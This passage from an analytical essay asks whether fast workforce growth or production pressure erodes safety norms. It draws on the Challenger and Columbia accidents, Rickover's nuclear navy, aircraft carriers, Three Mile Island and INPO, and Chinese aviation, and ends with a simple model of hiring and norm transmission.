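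So the change that Kaiser documents best came more from the strain on teaching than from the motives of recruits. It replaced one norm about what made a good physicist with another. Kaiser denies that this was a "dumbing down", because students of the 1950s and 1960s learned to solve problems that would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier.

Growth also affected which physicists a department kept, even when pay played no part. In the early 1950s Berkeley let go a young theorist whose teaching and research its chairman considered more than adequate. It did so because his work on the foundations of quantum field theory could not supply enough thesis topics for a department with more than 200 graduate students.

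These norms concerned how physicists should think and how much of their lives they should give to the work, not safety. A physicist who has never puzzled over the uncertainty principle can still handle a radioactive source properly. The field's closest equivalent to a safety concern was probably the danger of nuclear weapons, and that concern survived the boom. Veterans of the wartime bomb project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and physicists helped to launch the Pugwash conferences on arms control in 1957. In 1969, MIT staff and students founded the Union of Concerned Scientists. Two of its founders, Henry Kendall and Kurt Gottfried, had earned their doctorates in the middle of the boom. A few prominent campaigners are not evidence of what the average physicist thought, but they do show that when a field takes in thousands of well-paid recruits, some of them can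 still lead its movement for restraint.

### Do founders always say this?

Older members of any profession tend to think that the young lack their dedication. Slater called himself "a typical old fogey" and admitted missing the good old days. Nearly forty years later, in *Physics*, a letter to the same magazine, Nizami (2008) agreed with another writer that physicists had declined from craftsmen who did research for pleasure into mere professionals. Kaiser said in his lecture that the surviving data do not support the older generation's memories of a monkish student life before the war.

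Slater's comparison also had a built-in bias. The prewar students he named included Feynman, Oppenheimer and John Bardeen, who were famous by 1969, and he compared them with a whole generation of students who had not yet had time to become famous.

Better evidence would come from records made at the time. Caltech's doctoral students kept shared notebooks on their oral exams from 1929 to 1969, so Kaiser could trace how the questions changed without relying on anyone's memory. For motives, the equivalent would be a survey that asks each year's recruits the same questions in their first week, before colleagues have much chance to influence them. It should compare people of the same age, since a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old may differ for reasons unrelated to when they joined. Following the same people for several years would show whether their attitudes changed after they arrived, as crowding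 out predicts.

Even a steady decline among recruits would not prove that pay was responsible, because attitudes may have changed among young people generally. A researcher would also need to compare recruits with similar people who chose other fields, or to find a case where pay fell suddenly. The physics crash of the early 1970s might have been such a case. If money had been drawing less devoted people into physics, students who enrolled in 1972, when few jobs were in prospect, should have cared more about the subject than those who enrolled in 1965.

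## The view that pressure from above, not newcomers, wears norms down

On the dilution and selection views, newcomers cause the damage. On a third view, production pressure can erode a safety norm even among people who have done the work for years. Growth may happen at the same time, but it isn't the cause. If this is right, better induction and more careful hiring would do little good, and a field could lose its norms even while shrinking.

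### Drift toward the boundary

A well-known model of the process comes from Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which draws on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory into industrial accidents. In the model, workers always have some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits. If the work costs too much, the firm fails. If it takes too much effort, the workers can't keep it up. If it is done with too little care, there is an accident. Managers push the work away from the first limit, and workers move it away from the second by looking for easier methods, and both pressures move it toward the third.

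The movement happens in small steps. Conditions vary from day to day, so people keep trying slightly different ways of working, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. They tend to keep the ways that save time or money. Suppose an inspection takes 100 minutes, the equipment needs at least 60, and a crew whose members never change trims the time by 5% a year. The inspection becomes too short in the tenth year, although no single cut was longer than five minutes.

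Backup protections make the drift harder to see. If a plant has several defences against the same accident, nothing visible happens when one lapses, and how much care one person needs to take depends on which precautions people in other departments have already dropped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Separate decisions about extra equipment, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each made sense to the people who made them, but none of those people could see how the decisions combined. Safety campaigns counter the drift, but in this model they work only while they continue. Rasmussen thought it more promising to show workers where the boundary lies and let them practise near it.

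Rasmussen's model is a conceptual picture of accidents, with no measured quantities. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation, reproduced the drift caused by performance pressure, which shows that the model is coherent but not how often it is true. The model also supports the "bystander" claim less than it first seems to. In the model, workers would look for easier methods even without pressure from managers. Rasmussen's diagram of the strains on a safety system also lists changes in workers' competence and education separately from market pressure, so he considered the make-up of the workforce relevant.

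### How a departure becomes normal

Rasmussen's model explains the direction of the drift, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why the people involved don't notice it. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* she described the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because earlier ones did no visible harm. The first departure may look reasonable, or people may worry about it until it turns out well. Either way, it becomes the baseline for the next decision. The more often people defend a decision to colleagues, the harder they find it to reverse.

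In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan described three kinds of warning that fail to stop this. With mixed warnings, a good result follows a bad one, and engineers conclude that they have fixed the fault. Weak warnings arise in circumstances that seem too unusual to recur. Routine warnings become so familiar that engineers start to take the fault as a sign that the machine is behaving as expected.

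Vaughan wrote that newcomers may see the practice with fresh eyes and object to it, but then give way once colleagues explain the reasoning and tell them that this is how things are done here. In such cases socialisation has worked, but it has taught newcomers the worn-down norm, and more mentors would only spread that norm faster.

### The O-ring record

Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two solid-fuel boosters made by the contractor Morton Thiokol helped lift the shuttle. Each booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup in case the first failed. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident.

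Doubts about the joints began before the shuttle's first flight. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joints opened slightly under load when they should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos of protest in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either. By December 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not seal once a joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as having no backup. NASA's rules required a backup, but the agency waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

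The rings then came back damaged more and more often. These are all the flights on which inspectors found heat effects or damage on the O-rings of the booster joints, including the joints that held the nozzles:

| Flights | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | First erosion of a ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the top-level review before the next launch |
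| STS-6, April 1983 | Signs of heat on two nozzle rings | Changed the putty that shielded the rings that summer |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it |
| 41-C and 41-D, April and August 1984 | Erosion on both flights, and gas past a nozzle ring on the second | Kept flying during a review that was due in May 1984 and ended in August 1985 |
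| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas past the first ring in two segment joints, and heat on a second ring | Recorded the decision as "accept risk" |
| 51-D, 51-B and 51-G, April to June 1985 | Eroded nozzle rings on all three; on 51-B a first ring never sealed | Imposed a formal constraint on launches in July |
| 51-F to 61-C, July 1985 to January 1986 | Heat or damage on five of the six flights | Waived the constraint six times |

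Only two of the first nine flights appear in the table, compared with 12 of the next 15. NASA never recovered the boosters from one of the seven early flights that aren't listed.

A safety check probably caused part of the increase. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the rings to test the seal. The air could punch holes in the putty, and at ignition the holes focused jets of hot gas on the first ring. At low pressure, the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so the engineers raised the pressure, knowing that this would make more holes. The damage alarmed them less because they thought they understood its cause.

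The limit they set also left little margin. Laboratory tests had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, just above the calculated maximum loss of 0.090. The ring that never sealed on 51-B had lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Presidential Commission that the calculation assumed the first ring had sealed. He blamed the failure on a leak test done at too low a pressure, and the flights continued.

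The reasons for accepting the damage also stopped matching the joint's official classification. In February 1985, more than two years after NASA had listed the joint as having no backup, presenters at the top-level review called the damage acceptable partly because of "redundancy". On 31 July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill people. By then the accepted standard had moved from no contact with hot gas to limited damage on the first ring, and then to damage that the second ring might have to contain.

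### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that temperatures at the launch site in Florida would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C) overnight. The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), on 51-C. More soot had also leaked past a first ring on that flight than on any other. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

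The main telephone conference between Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center began at 8.45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. By his own account, he may also have said that the rule might make the shuttle wait until April.

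Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, using photographs and a sketch of the joint, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended a launch, and when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument. No one had invited a safety representative to the call, which surprised the Presidential Commission.

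Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the booster was ready to fly. Lund told the Presidential Commission that on that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the reversal until days later. His account clearly describes the loss of a safety norm. Hardy, however, remembered the discussion as much like those before many other flights.

The engineers could not prove their case, partly because the discussion centred on two flights. One was 51-C. On the other, gas had passed the rings at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature did not matter. In the Commission's table of all the flights, the joints between segments showed heat or damage on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Better analysis might have won the argument, so the disaster was not only a failure of norms. But under the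 usual burden of proof, the engineers would not have had to prove their case.

### Experienced people and fewer safety staff

Few of the people involved were new. Ray had been objecting to the joint since 1977. Hardy had managed the booster project in 1979, and Lund said he had dealt with Marshall "for a long time". The relative newcomer was Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who had spent less than three years on the programme. While the private discussion went on in Utah, he challenged Mulloy in Florida, saying the motor was not qualified for such cold and that he would not want to defend the launch before a board of inquiry. Newcomers who hadn't learned to accept the damage were evidently not the problem here, although these few careers don't show what share of staff at either organisation was new.

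NASA also cut its safety staff instead of expanding it as flights rose from two in 1981 to nine in 1985, and it left more of the checking to contractors. The remaining specialists had more to inspect and less power to run their own tests.

How the pressure worked is less certain. Boisjoly thought Thiokol's managers were under great pressure to launch, while Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Each man had a reputation to protect. The Commission put most of the blame on managers who had minimised the problem. Vaughan disagreed, writing that "No one was playing ‘Russian roulette’", in a passage quoted by Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, the engineers and managers sincerely believed that it was safe to fly and that they had followed the rules. NASA did ground the shuttle for obvious dangers such as a cracked fuel duct, but its budget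 and schedule left no time to thoroughly study ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

If Vaughan is right, pressure mostly changed what people believed and seldom forced them to act against their beliefs. A safety survey at Marshall in 1985 might therefore have found plenty of concern for safety.

### Columbia

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and again all seven crew died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Foam had been striking shuttles for years. A few days after the accident, the programme manager held up a similar piece and said, "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that "a pattern of acceptance" prevailed throughout the organisation without enough engineering evidence to justify it.

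NASA had made extensive changes after Challenger. It tracked faults over time, brought astronauts into management and let engineers attend every level of review. The managers responsible for the Challenger decision had moved to other jobs or retired early. Then budgets fell and NASA cut its safety staff again, while it had to keep to a schedule for building the International Space Station. The same pattern returned under different managers, which suggests the pressures mattered more than the individuals.

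When a team shrinks, it can also lose the people who understand a hazard, without the influx of recruits that dilution requires. Vaughan reports that the contractor Boeing lost staff when it relocated its shuttle work, and that this weakened its analysis of the foam.

The two accidents are strong evidence that a norm can erode without a hiring boom. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Both happened at one agency, and investigators studied them because they ended in disaster. Other organisations may have kept their standards under equal pressure without anyone writing a report about it.

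### Driving out the people who hold the norm

At NASA the experienced staff mostly stayed and changed their standards. Leaders can also wear down a norm by causing the people who hold it to leave. The best evidence on this comes from *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley. The researchers asked each founder how they had originally meant to run the workforce, and each current chief executive how they meant to run it now. They compared the answers on three points: why employees would stay (affection for the firm, interesting work or money), how managers would coordinate the work, and what the firm looked for in recruits. They then compared the changes with yearly staff turnover at the 101 firms that supplied usable figures for 1991 to 1995.

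Firms that had moved further from the founder's model lost more staff. The simplest version of the analysis implies that about 7% of employees left each year where the model hadn't changed, and about 21% where it had changed on all three points. (The paper gives the gap as 3.92 percentage points, but that figure is the square of the difference between the two rates' square roots.) The link remained after adjusting for the firm's age, size and industry. A new chief executive made little difference to turnover unless the model changed too.

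The losses seem to have been mainly among long-serving staff. For each point that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' tenure was about 4.6 percentage points lower, after adjustment for turnover and other factors. The share with six months or less was about five percentage points higher. If new hires who fit in poorly had been the ones leaving, the long-serving share should have been higher.

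Baron and colleagues could not date the changes in firms' employment models, so some firms may have changed their model because people were already leaving. They inferred who left from the tenure of those who remained, and called that part of the work exploratory. The models also covered employment in general, not attitudes to safety. If a founder's model was careless, replacing it might even help.

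Still, the mechanism could matter a great deal. If 7% of staff leave each year, about 70% of the original staff remain after five years, compared with only 31% if 21% leave each year. At the higher rate, a firm that replaces the people who leave, without growing, also has three times the share of newcomers each year. An observer who found weak norms and many newcomers might blame dilution, when the leaders had driven out the people who held the norm.

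Firms tended to lose more staff when they abandoned a close-knit model based on loyalty, or one built around star scientists, than when they abandoned a bureaucratic one. Moving toward bureaucracy usually raised turnover, so a firm that writes down its safety norms may lose some of the people it learned them from.

### Telling growth and pressure apart

Supporters of the dilution view can accept all of this and still argue that growth can be harmful. The Challenger case shows that a norm can erode without an influx of newcomers, but not what would have happened with one. Outside NASA, a surge in demand often causes both growth and pressure, because customers want more and want it sooner, and the firm hires people to supply it. Frontier AI companies, for example, are hiring while they compete with one another. When hiring and pressure rise together, a simple correlation between hiring and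 accidents can't show which of them caused the accidents.

Newcomers may also give way to pressure more easily. They don't yet know which deadlines a manager will move or which checks their colleagues refuse to skip, and they have less standing to refuse. Vaughan's remark about newcomers who object and then give way supports this. McDonald is a counterexample, although he was a senior manager and new only to the programme. Lund, meanwhile, changed his recommendation despite his long experience. If newcomers do resist less, growth and pressure together would do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

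The most useful cases are those in which only one of them is present:

| | Stable workforce | Fast-growing workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Little pressure | Neither view predicts erosion | Only the dilution view predicts erosion |
| Strong pressure | Only the pressure view predicts erosion | Both views predict erosion |

NASA comes close to being a case of strong pressure without growth. Growth without pressure is harder to find. The American biodefence laboratories had generous funding after 2001, but their cleared workforce grew too slowly for them to be a good test. A better test would be an organisation that hires well ahead of demand, so that each experienced person has no more work than before. Researchers could also compare teams in one company that face the same deadlines but have different proportions of newcomers.

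Surveys that follow individuals could also help distinguish pressure from dilution by newcomers. Veterans' scores should fall as deadlines tighten if pressure is the cause, but dilution should leave them unchanged. The surveys would need to include people who left, since the most careful veterans may be the ones who resign.

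## The view that growth can strengthen safety

The fourth view holds that fields solve the safety problems caused by growth through formalisation, which means replacing unwritten norms with written rules, training, licences, inspection and audit. A laboratory of ten people can manage without a written rule about unattended reactions because everyone knows what the others are doing. In a company of a thousand, someone who has never heard of the danger will eventually leave a reaction unattended. Growth may wear down the old norm, but it also gives the field a reason to create stronger safeguards, just as Wikipedia wrote down its rules when its number of editors grew.

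Growth spreads the work of preparing safety training over more recruits. Suppose a good safety course takes 2,000 hours to prepare. For ten recruits that is 200 hours each, and mentoring would probably work better. For a thousand recruits it is two hours each, whereas mentoring takes about as much time for the thousandth recruit as for the first, and growth makes mentors scarce. A large field can also support a wider range of safety expertise. If one worker in a hundred works only on safety, a field of 100 has one person to cover every hazard, while a field of 5,000 has 50 who can specialize in different hazards.

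A bigger field also learns about its mistakes sooner, but only because it makes more of them. If a reactor has a serious accident once in 1,000 years of operation, a country with ten reactors will wait an average of 100 years for its first accident, and a country with a hundred will wait ten. Strict rules tend to look like a needless expense before an accident.

Newcomers may help by questioning habits that veterans no longer notice. In Vaughan's account of NASA, newcomers who did this tended to drop their questions once colleagues explained how things were done, so the benefit depends on whether anyone is required to consider their questions.

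### The nuclear navy

The US Navy's first nuclear-powered submarine, *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955. By May 1979 the Navy had 127 nuclear-powered ships, and its reactors had run for more than 1,800 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had run the programme from the start, explained his methods to Congress in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979).

The first crews were experienced sailors, but the programme soon needed more officers than the fleet could supply. From 1960 it took top students straight from the Naval Academy and other colleges, and by 1979 more than 95% of its new officers came that way. On a new ship's first sea trials, more than half the crew had never been to sea. If the dilution view is right, the programme should have had safety problems.

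Rickover relied on selection and training to keep growth from eroding safety norms in the U.S. Navy's nuclear programme. Several of his senior staff interviewed every officer candidate before he interviewed them himself. Senior naval officers kept urging him to take anyone who met the academic standard, but he refused because he thought that some people who could pass the course should never have charge of a reactor. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster* complains that the stories about these notorious interviews have obscured their purpose. When growth brought in more enlisted men who failed the training, the programme raised its entry requirements instead of making the course easier, as an organisation short of people might have done.

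Recruits to the nuclear navy trained for a year before joining a ship. They spent six months in a classroom, with about 700 hours of teaching and no multiple-choice exams, and then six months running a real reactor on land. Rickover distrusted simulators because he thought they taught people that mistakes had no consequences. Once on board, each recruit had to qualify again. The heads of the school's academic departments had all been engineer officers on nuclear ships. The school therefore still needed scarce veterans, but each could teach a whole class.

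He also required the captain of every nuclear ship to write to him regularly about problems with the propulsion plant, and his staff added what they learned from one plant to the manuals for the others. He held the senior post in both the Navy and the civilian atomic agency, so neither could leave a problem to the other. Holding both posts gave him the standing to resist production pressure. When people pressed him to make ships lighter by cutting the radiation shielding, he answered that removing 100 tons of it would make a typical submarine only 2% lighter and expose its crew to ten times as much radiation.

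Rickover was describing his own programme. It had no accidents in 1,800 reactor-years, but the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as one per 600 reactor-years. The radiation figures are better evidence. From 1966, the peak year for exposure, to 1978, the total exposure of crews and shipyard workers fell by about three-quarters while the number of ships nearly doubled, so exposure per ship fell to roughly an eighth of its 1966 level.

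The same Navy was less careful about flooding, and its strict norms about reactors evidently did not spread to pipework until after the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank on a test dive in 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and they criticised the specifications, the shipyard's work and the maintenance. Within two months the Navy had set up SUBSAFE, which certifies the parts that keep a submarine watertight and let it recover from flooding. The Navy lost another nuclear submarine, *Scorpion*, in 1968, but has never lost one with full SUBSAFE certification.

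### Aircraft carriers

The crew of an American aircraft carrier stays about the same size, but Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that almost the whole crew turned over about every 40 months, and half the officers every year. Newcomers therefore made up about 30% of the crew and about 50% of the officers. The officers' figure is close to the 55% in a workforce that doubles in a year.

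The three Berkeley academics spent time aboard two carriers, USS *Carl Vinson* and USS *Enterprise*. On a carrier, jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the people handling them are about 20 years old. A cable stops each jet, and the crew has to set four braking engines by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. By *Enterprise*'s 250,000th landing in 1987, its crews had made about a million of these settings, and no recorded error in them had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced staff guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in 20 years, though crews did not record errors they caught in time.

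Rochlin and colleagues give three reasons why the turnover did so little harm. Long-serving chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, moved between similar ships and took their knowledge with them. Many of the officers had served on other carriers. People left and arrived a few at a time, so a newcomer always joined a crew that knew its work. The ship seemed to the researchers like "one gigantic school", in which everyone except the most junior was teaching somebody.

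Newcomers also had some power. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop operations if they saw a danger, and nobody would punish a false alarm. Young officers arrived with new ideas and old chiefs defended the established way, so they repeatedly argued over even standard procedures. The researchers thought that this protected the ship from the complacency of a stable workplace. This was only their impression, since they did not compare ships with different rates of turnover. They also saw useful improvements disappear when the people who had made them left.

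Their account doesn't fit the formalisation view very well, because so much of what the crew knew was unwritten. The manuals recorded past errors and what to avoid, but not how to make the whole deck work smoothly. One senior chief said of them, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it." Formal ranks and procedures supported teaching by experienced people but could not replace it.

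That teaching also took time. One carrier's preparation was cut by two weeks to save money, so it had to finish training during a difficult exercise, which visibly raised the risks to people and equipment. A newly built carrier had even more to learn, as Stinchcombe's liability of newness would predict, and its first crew could not arrange the aircraft on deck effectively. If the Navy had doubled its number of carriers in a year, each would have had about half as many experienced chiefs.

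The long-run record is impressive but hard to interpret. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These figures cover all naval aircraft and are not adjusted for hours flown. The Navy also introduced angled decks and better landing systems, so its norms explain only part of the decline.

### Three Mile Island

Civilian nuclear power in the United States grew quickly in the early 1970s. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Generating Units, 1955-2011* counts 20 operable reactors at the end of 1970, 27 at the end of 1972, 55 at the end of 1974 and 70 at the end of 1978.

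On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The reactor had been in commercial service for only three months, but the four operators on duty were all veterans of the nuclear navy. They had learned in training never to let the tank that controls the system's pressure fill completely with water, and they kept to that rule while the core was running dry. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators had made a similar mistake, but nobody had passed the lesson on.

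President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny. It found that the operators' training had met the regulator's standards, but it called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*. The industry had gained plenty of formal rules as it grew, but they had not prevented the accident. The commission wrote in its recommendations that meeting government regulations does not guarantee safety, and that the industry must also set and police its own standards. It recommended that every company have a separate safety group reporting to senior managers, and that no company receive an operating licence unless it could show it was competent.

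The commission also wanted pay high enough to attract well-qualified senior operators. This complicates at least the simplest form of the selection view. Higher pay may attract people who care less about a field's founding cause, but a shortage of skill can be the more urgent danger in a reactor's control room.

### The industry inspects itself

The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees gives the fullest account in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews. He found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling. His title refers to the companies' new understanding that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

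Under the Price-Anderson Act, a major accident at one nuclear plant could also oblige the owners of all the others to help pay the damages. Devanney, a critic of the official regulator, argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were in effect one another's insurers.

INPO sends about 20 people to review each site roughly every two years. Some are permanent staff and others are on loan from rival companies. By 2010 about 13,000 experts had taken part in reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, and they took better methods home with them. After each review, INPO grades the plant from one to five. Once a year, in a private meeting, its president tells the companies' chief executives all the grades, and those with poor grades have to explain themselves to the others. The industry's insurer charges poorly graded plants more, and a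 company that left INPO would have great difficulty getting insurance.

None of this worked immediately. Wallace recounts in a presentation on the institute that some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more power. INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators slept on duty. Its inspectors complained about the plant for more than two years before the official regulator shut it down in 1987. INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure seems to have needed the backing of a regulator with legal powers.

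The industry's record did improve. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, workers' total radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s, and no American power reactor has melted down since. But in 2002, after INPO had been inspecting Davis-Besse for two decades, workers at the plant, site of the earlier valve failure, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure.

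The industry also did not grow fast while its safety record was improving. It went from 69 reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 at the end of 1990, or about 4.5% a year, as companies finished plants they had started earlier. It then stopped growing, and NucNet counts only three new reactors since 1996. The Three Mile Island accident helped bring about both the creation of INPO and the end of the building boom, so inspection improved and growth slowed at about the same time.

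### Chinese civil aviation

China's airlines kept growing while their safety record improved. They carried about 17 million passengers in 1990 and 34 million in 1993. The government had recently split the state airline into competing companies, and local authorities had started others. In November 1992 a Boeing 737 hit a mountain near Guilin, killing 141 people. In June 1994 a Tupolev Tu-154 broke up after leaving Xi'an, killing 160. Maintenance workers had caused the crash by swapping two connections in the plane's autopilot.

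The regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), rewrote its rules during the 1990s to follow American ones and got training help from Boeing and the US aviation authority. From 1998 it required airliners to carry recorders that airlines could easily read after ordinary flights. An airline could then spot a pilot who regularly came in to land too fast before a crash happened. The CAAC also limited growth. It stopped taking applications for new airlines from 2007 until 2010, and it has restricted the number of flights at crowded airports.

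Fatal crashes nevertheless continued in 1997, 1999, 2000, 2002 and 2004. In August 2010, an aircraft of Henan Airlines, a small and fairly new carrier, crashed in fog at Yichun, killing 44 people. Its captain had descended below the permitted height without seeing the runway. Chinese airlines then went more than eleven years without a fatal crash, while annual passenger numbers rose from 268 million in 2010 to 660 million in 2019. In March 2022, a China Eastern 737 crashed, killing all 132 people on board.

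This is good evidence that a large industry can grow by about 10% a year and stay very safe. It is weaker evidence that the CAAC's rules were responsible. Flying became safer in most of the world over the same period, and Chinese airlines replaced their Soviet-built aircraft with newer Western ones. Some pilots also evaded the rules. In a check that ended in 2009, the CAAC found that more than 200 had falsified their flying experience. About half worked for Shenzhen Airlines, the parent company of Henan Airlines.

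### What the cases have in common

Each case had an authority that could overrule the people doing the work. Rickover and the CAAC had this power directly, a carrier has a captain and an admiral, and INPO could call on the regulator and the insurers. These authorities also heard about failures quickly. A carrier's crew sees within seconds whether a landing has gone wrong, and INPO circulates lessons from one plant to the rest. This would be much harder to copy in a field where mistakes take years to appear.

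Most of the authorities could also keep people or companies out. Rickover turned away officers, the CAAC turned away new airlines, and American power companies needed a licence for each reactor. Aircraft carriers are a partial exception. A captain takes the crew the Navy sends, but the Navy tests a ship's readiness before it deploys. Refusing entrants can slow growth, so some of these successes may be due to limits on growth as well as to formalisation.

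Shared liability is clearest in American nuclear power. A Navy crew shares physical danger, but Chinese airlines did not have to pay for one another's crashes.

The growth figures are less favourable to the formalisation view than the safety records:

| Case | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear-powered ships | 1955–1966 | About 45%, starting from one ship |
| US nuclear-powered ships | 1966–1978 | About 6% |
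| US power reactors | 1970–1975 | 23% |
| US power reactors | 1979–1990 | 4.5% |
| Chinese airline passengers | 1990–1993 | 27% |
| Chinese airline passengers | 2010–2019 | 11% |

The 1966 number of ships is an estimate from Rickover's statement that the fleet nearly doubled by 1978. Civilian nuclear power grew fastest shortly before Three Mile Island, and Chinese aviation grew fastest around the time of the Guilin and Xi'an crashes. Both industries had their safest years after growth had slowed. Only the nuclear navy seems to have kept its reactors safe during very rapid growth, and it began with a single ship. The figures count ships, reactors and passengers, which may have grown faster or slower than the workforce.

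In his slides, James Ellis, a retired admiral and former president of INPO, lists reasons its methods might not work outside the nuclear industry. He notes that the industry had one accident that changed everyone's mind, that its companies competed little because they mostly served separate regions, that their technology was almost identical, and that they had few trade secrets to protect. Rivals racing to sell different products would have more reason to hide their problems, which would make INPO's methods harder to apply to AI companies.

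### Why the cases may mislead

These organisations are famous because they succeeded. Rochlin and colleagues chose carriers because they seemed to run dangerous operations with very few failures. To learn whether formalisation works, a researcher would also need to study fields that adopted strict rules and had disasters anyway. NASA, for example, added reviews and tracked faults after Challenger and still lost Columbia. The book *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the early researchers studied only parts of larger organisations, such as a carrier's flight operations, which may not be typical of the rest. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that reliability and safety are different properties. The operators at Three Mile Island reliably followed their rule about the pressure tank, and this made the accident worse.

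Reform also tended to come late. SUBSAFE followed the loss of *Thresher*, INPO followed Three Mile Island, and many of China's reforms followed the crashes of the early 1990s. Only Rickover's reactor programme was strict from the beginning, and it had a single customer, steady support from Congress and a leader with unusual powers. A field that can survive its first disaster may become safer afterwards, but this is little reassurance for a field whose first disaster could be too large to recover from.

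Rules can also outlive the reasons for them. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story, probably a legend, about an officer who watched a gun crew and asked what one of the men was for. Nobody knew until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man's job had been to hold the horses. A pointless step wastes a man's time, but a crew that no longer knows the reasons for its drill may just as easily drop a step that matters.

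Rickover saw the same problem in people who wanted to copy him. An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering trouble once asked him for a single procedure that the nuclear programme used to find faulty equipment, but got no benefit from it. Rickover told Congress that the admiral had only been looking for a simple answer, and that each element of the programme depended on all the others.

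## Can norms be passed on as fast as people arrive?

The nuclear navy gave its recruits a year of schooling before they joined a ship, and aircraft carriers took in newcomers a few at a time. Both methods seem to have kept teaching ahead of hiring. Whether a faster-growing field could do the same depends on how many people arrive, how much of the norm they already know and how quickly they learn the rest. A small model illustrates how these quantities fit together, but its numbers are invented, so it is not a forecast.

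### A model of hiring and teaching

Let M be the average strength of a safety norm in a group, from 0 (nobody holds it) to 1 (everybody holds it fully). Recruits arrive once a year and make up a fraction f of the group, which is the newcomer share. They bring the norm at strength s. Over the following year, training closes a fraction L of the gap between each person's strength and 1. When the next recruits arrive, the average is

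next M = (1 − f)[M + L(1 − M)] + fs

The square bracket holds the level that existing members have reached after a year of training, and fs is the recruits' contribution. If f, s and L stay the same, M settles at

M = ((1 − f)L + fs) / (1 − (1 − f)(1 − L))

Suppose recruits arrive with s = 0.3, training closes half the gap each year (L = 0.5), and 10% of people leave each year. In a group that grows by 5% a year, newcomers make up 14% of the group and M settles at about 0.83. In a group that doubles every year, they make up 55% and M settles at about 0.50. If the slow-growing group began to double every year, M would fall from 0.83 to 0.58 in the first year and to 0.52 in the second. The norm would then barely weaken further, even if the group kept doubling.

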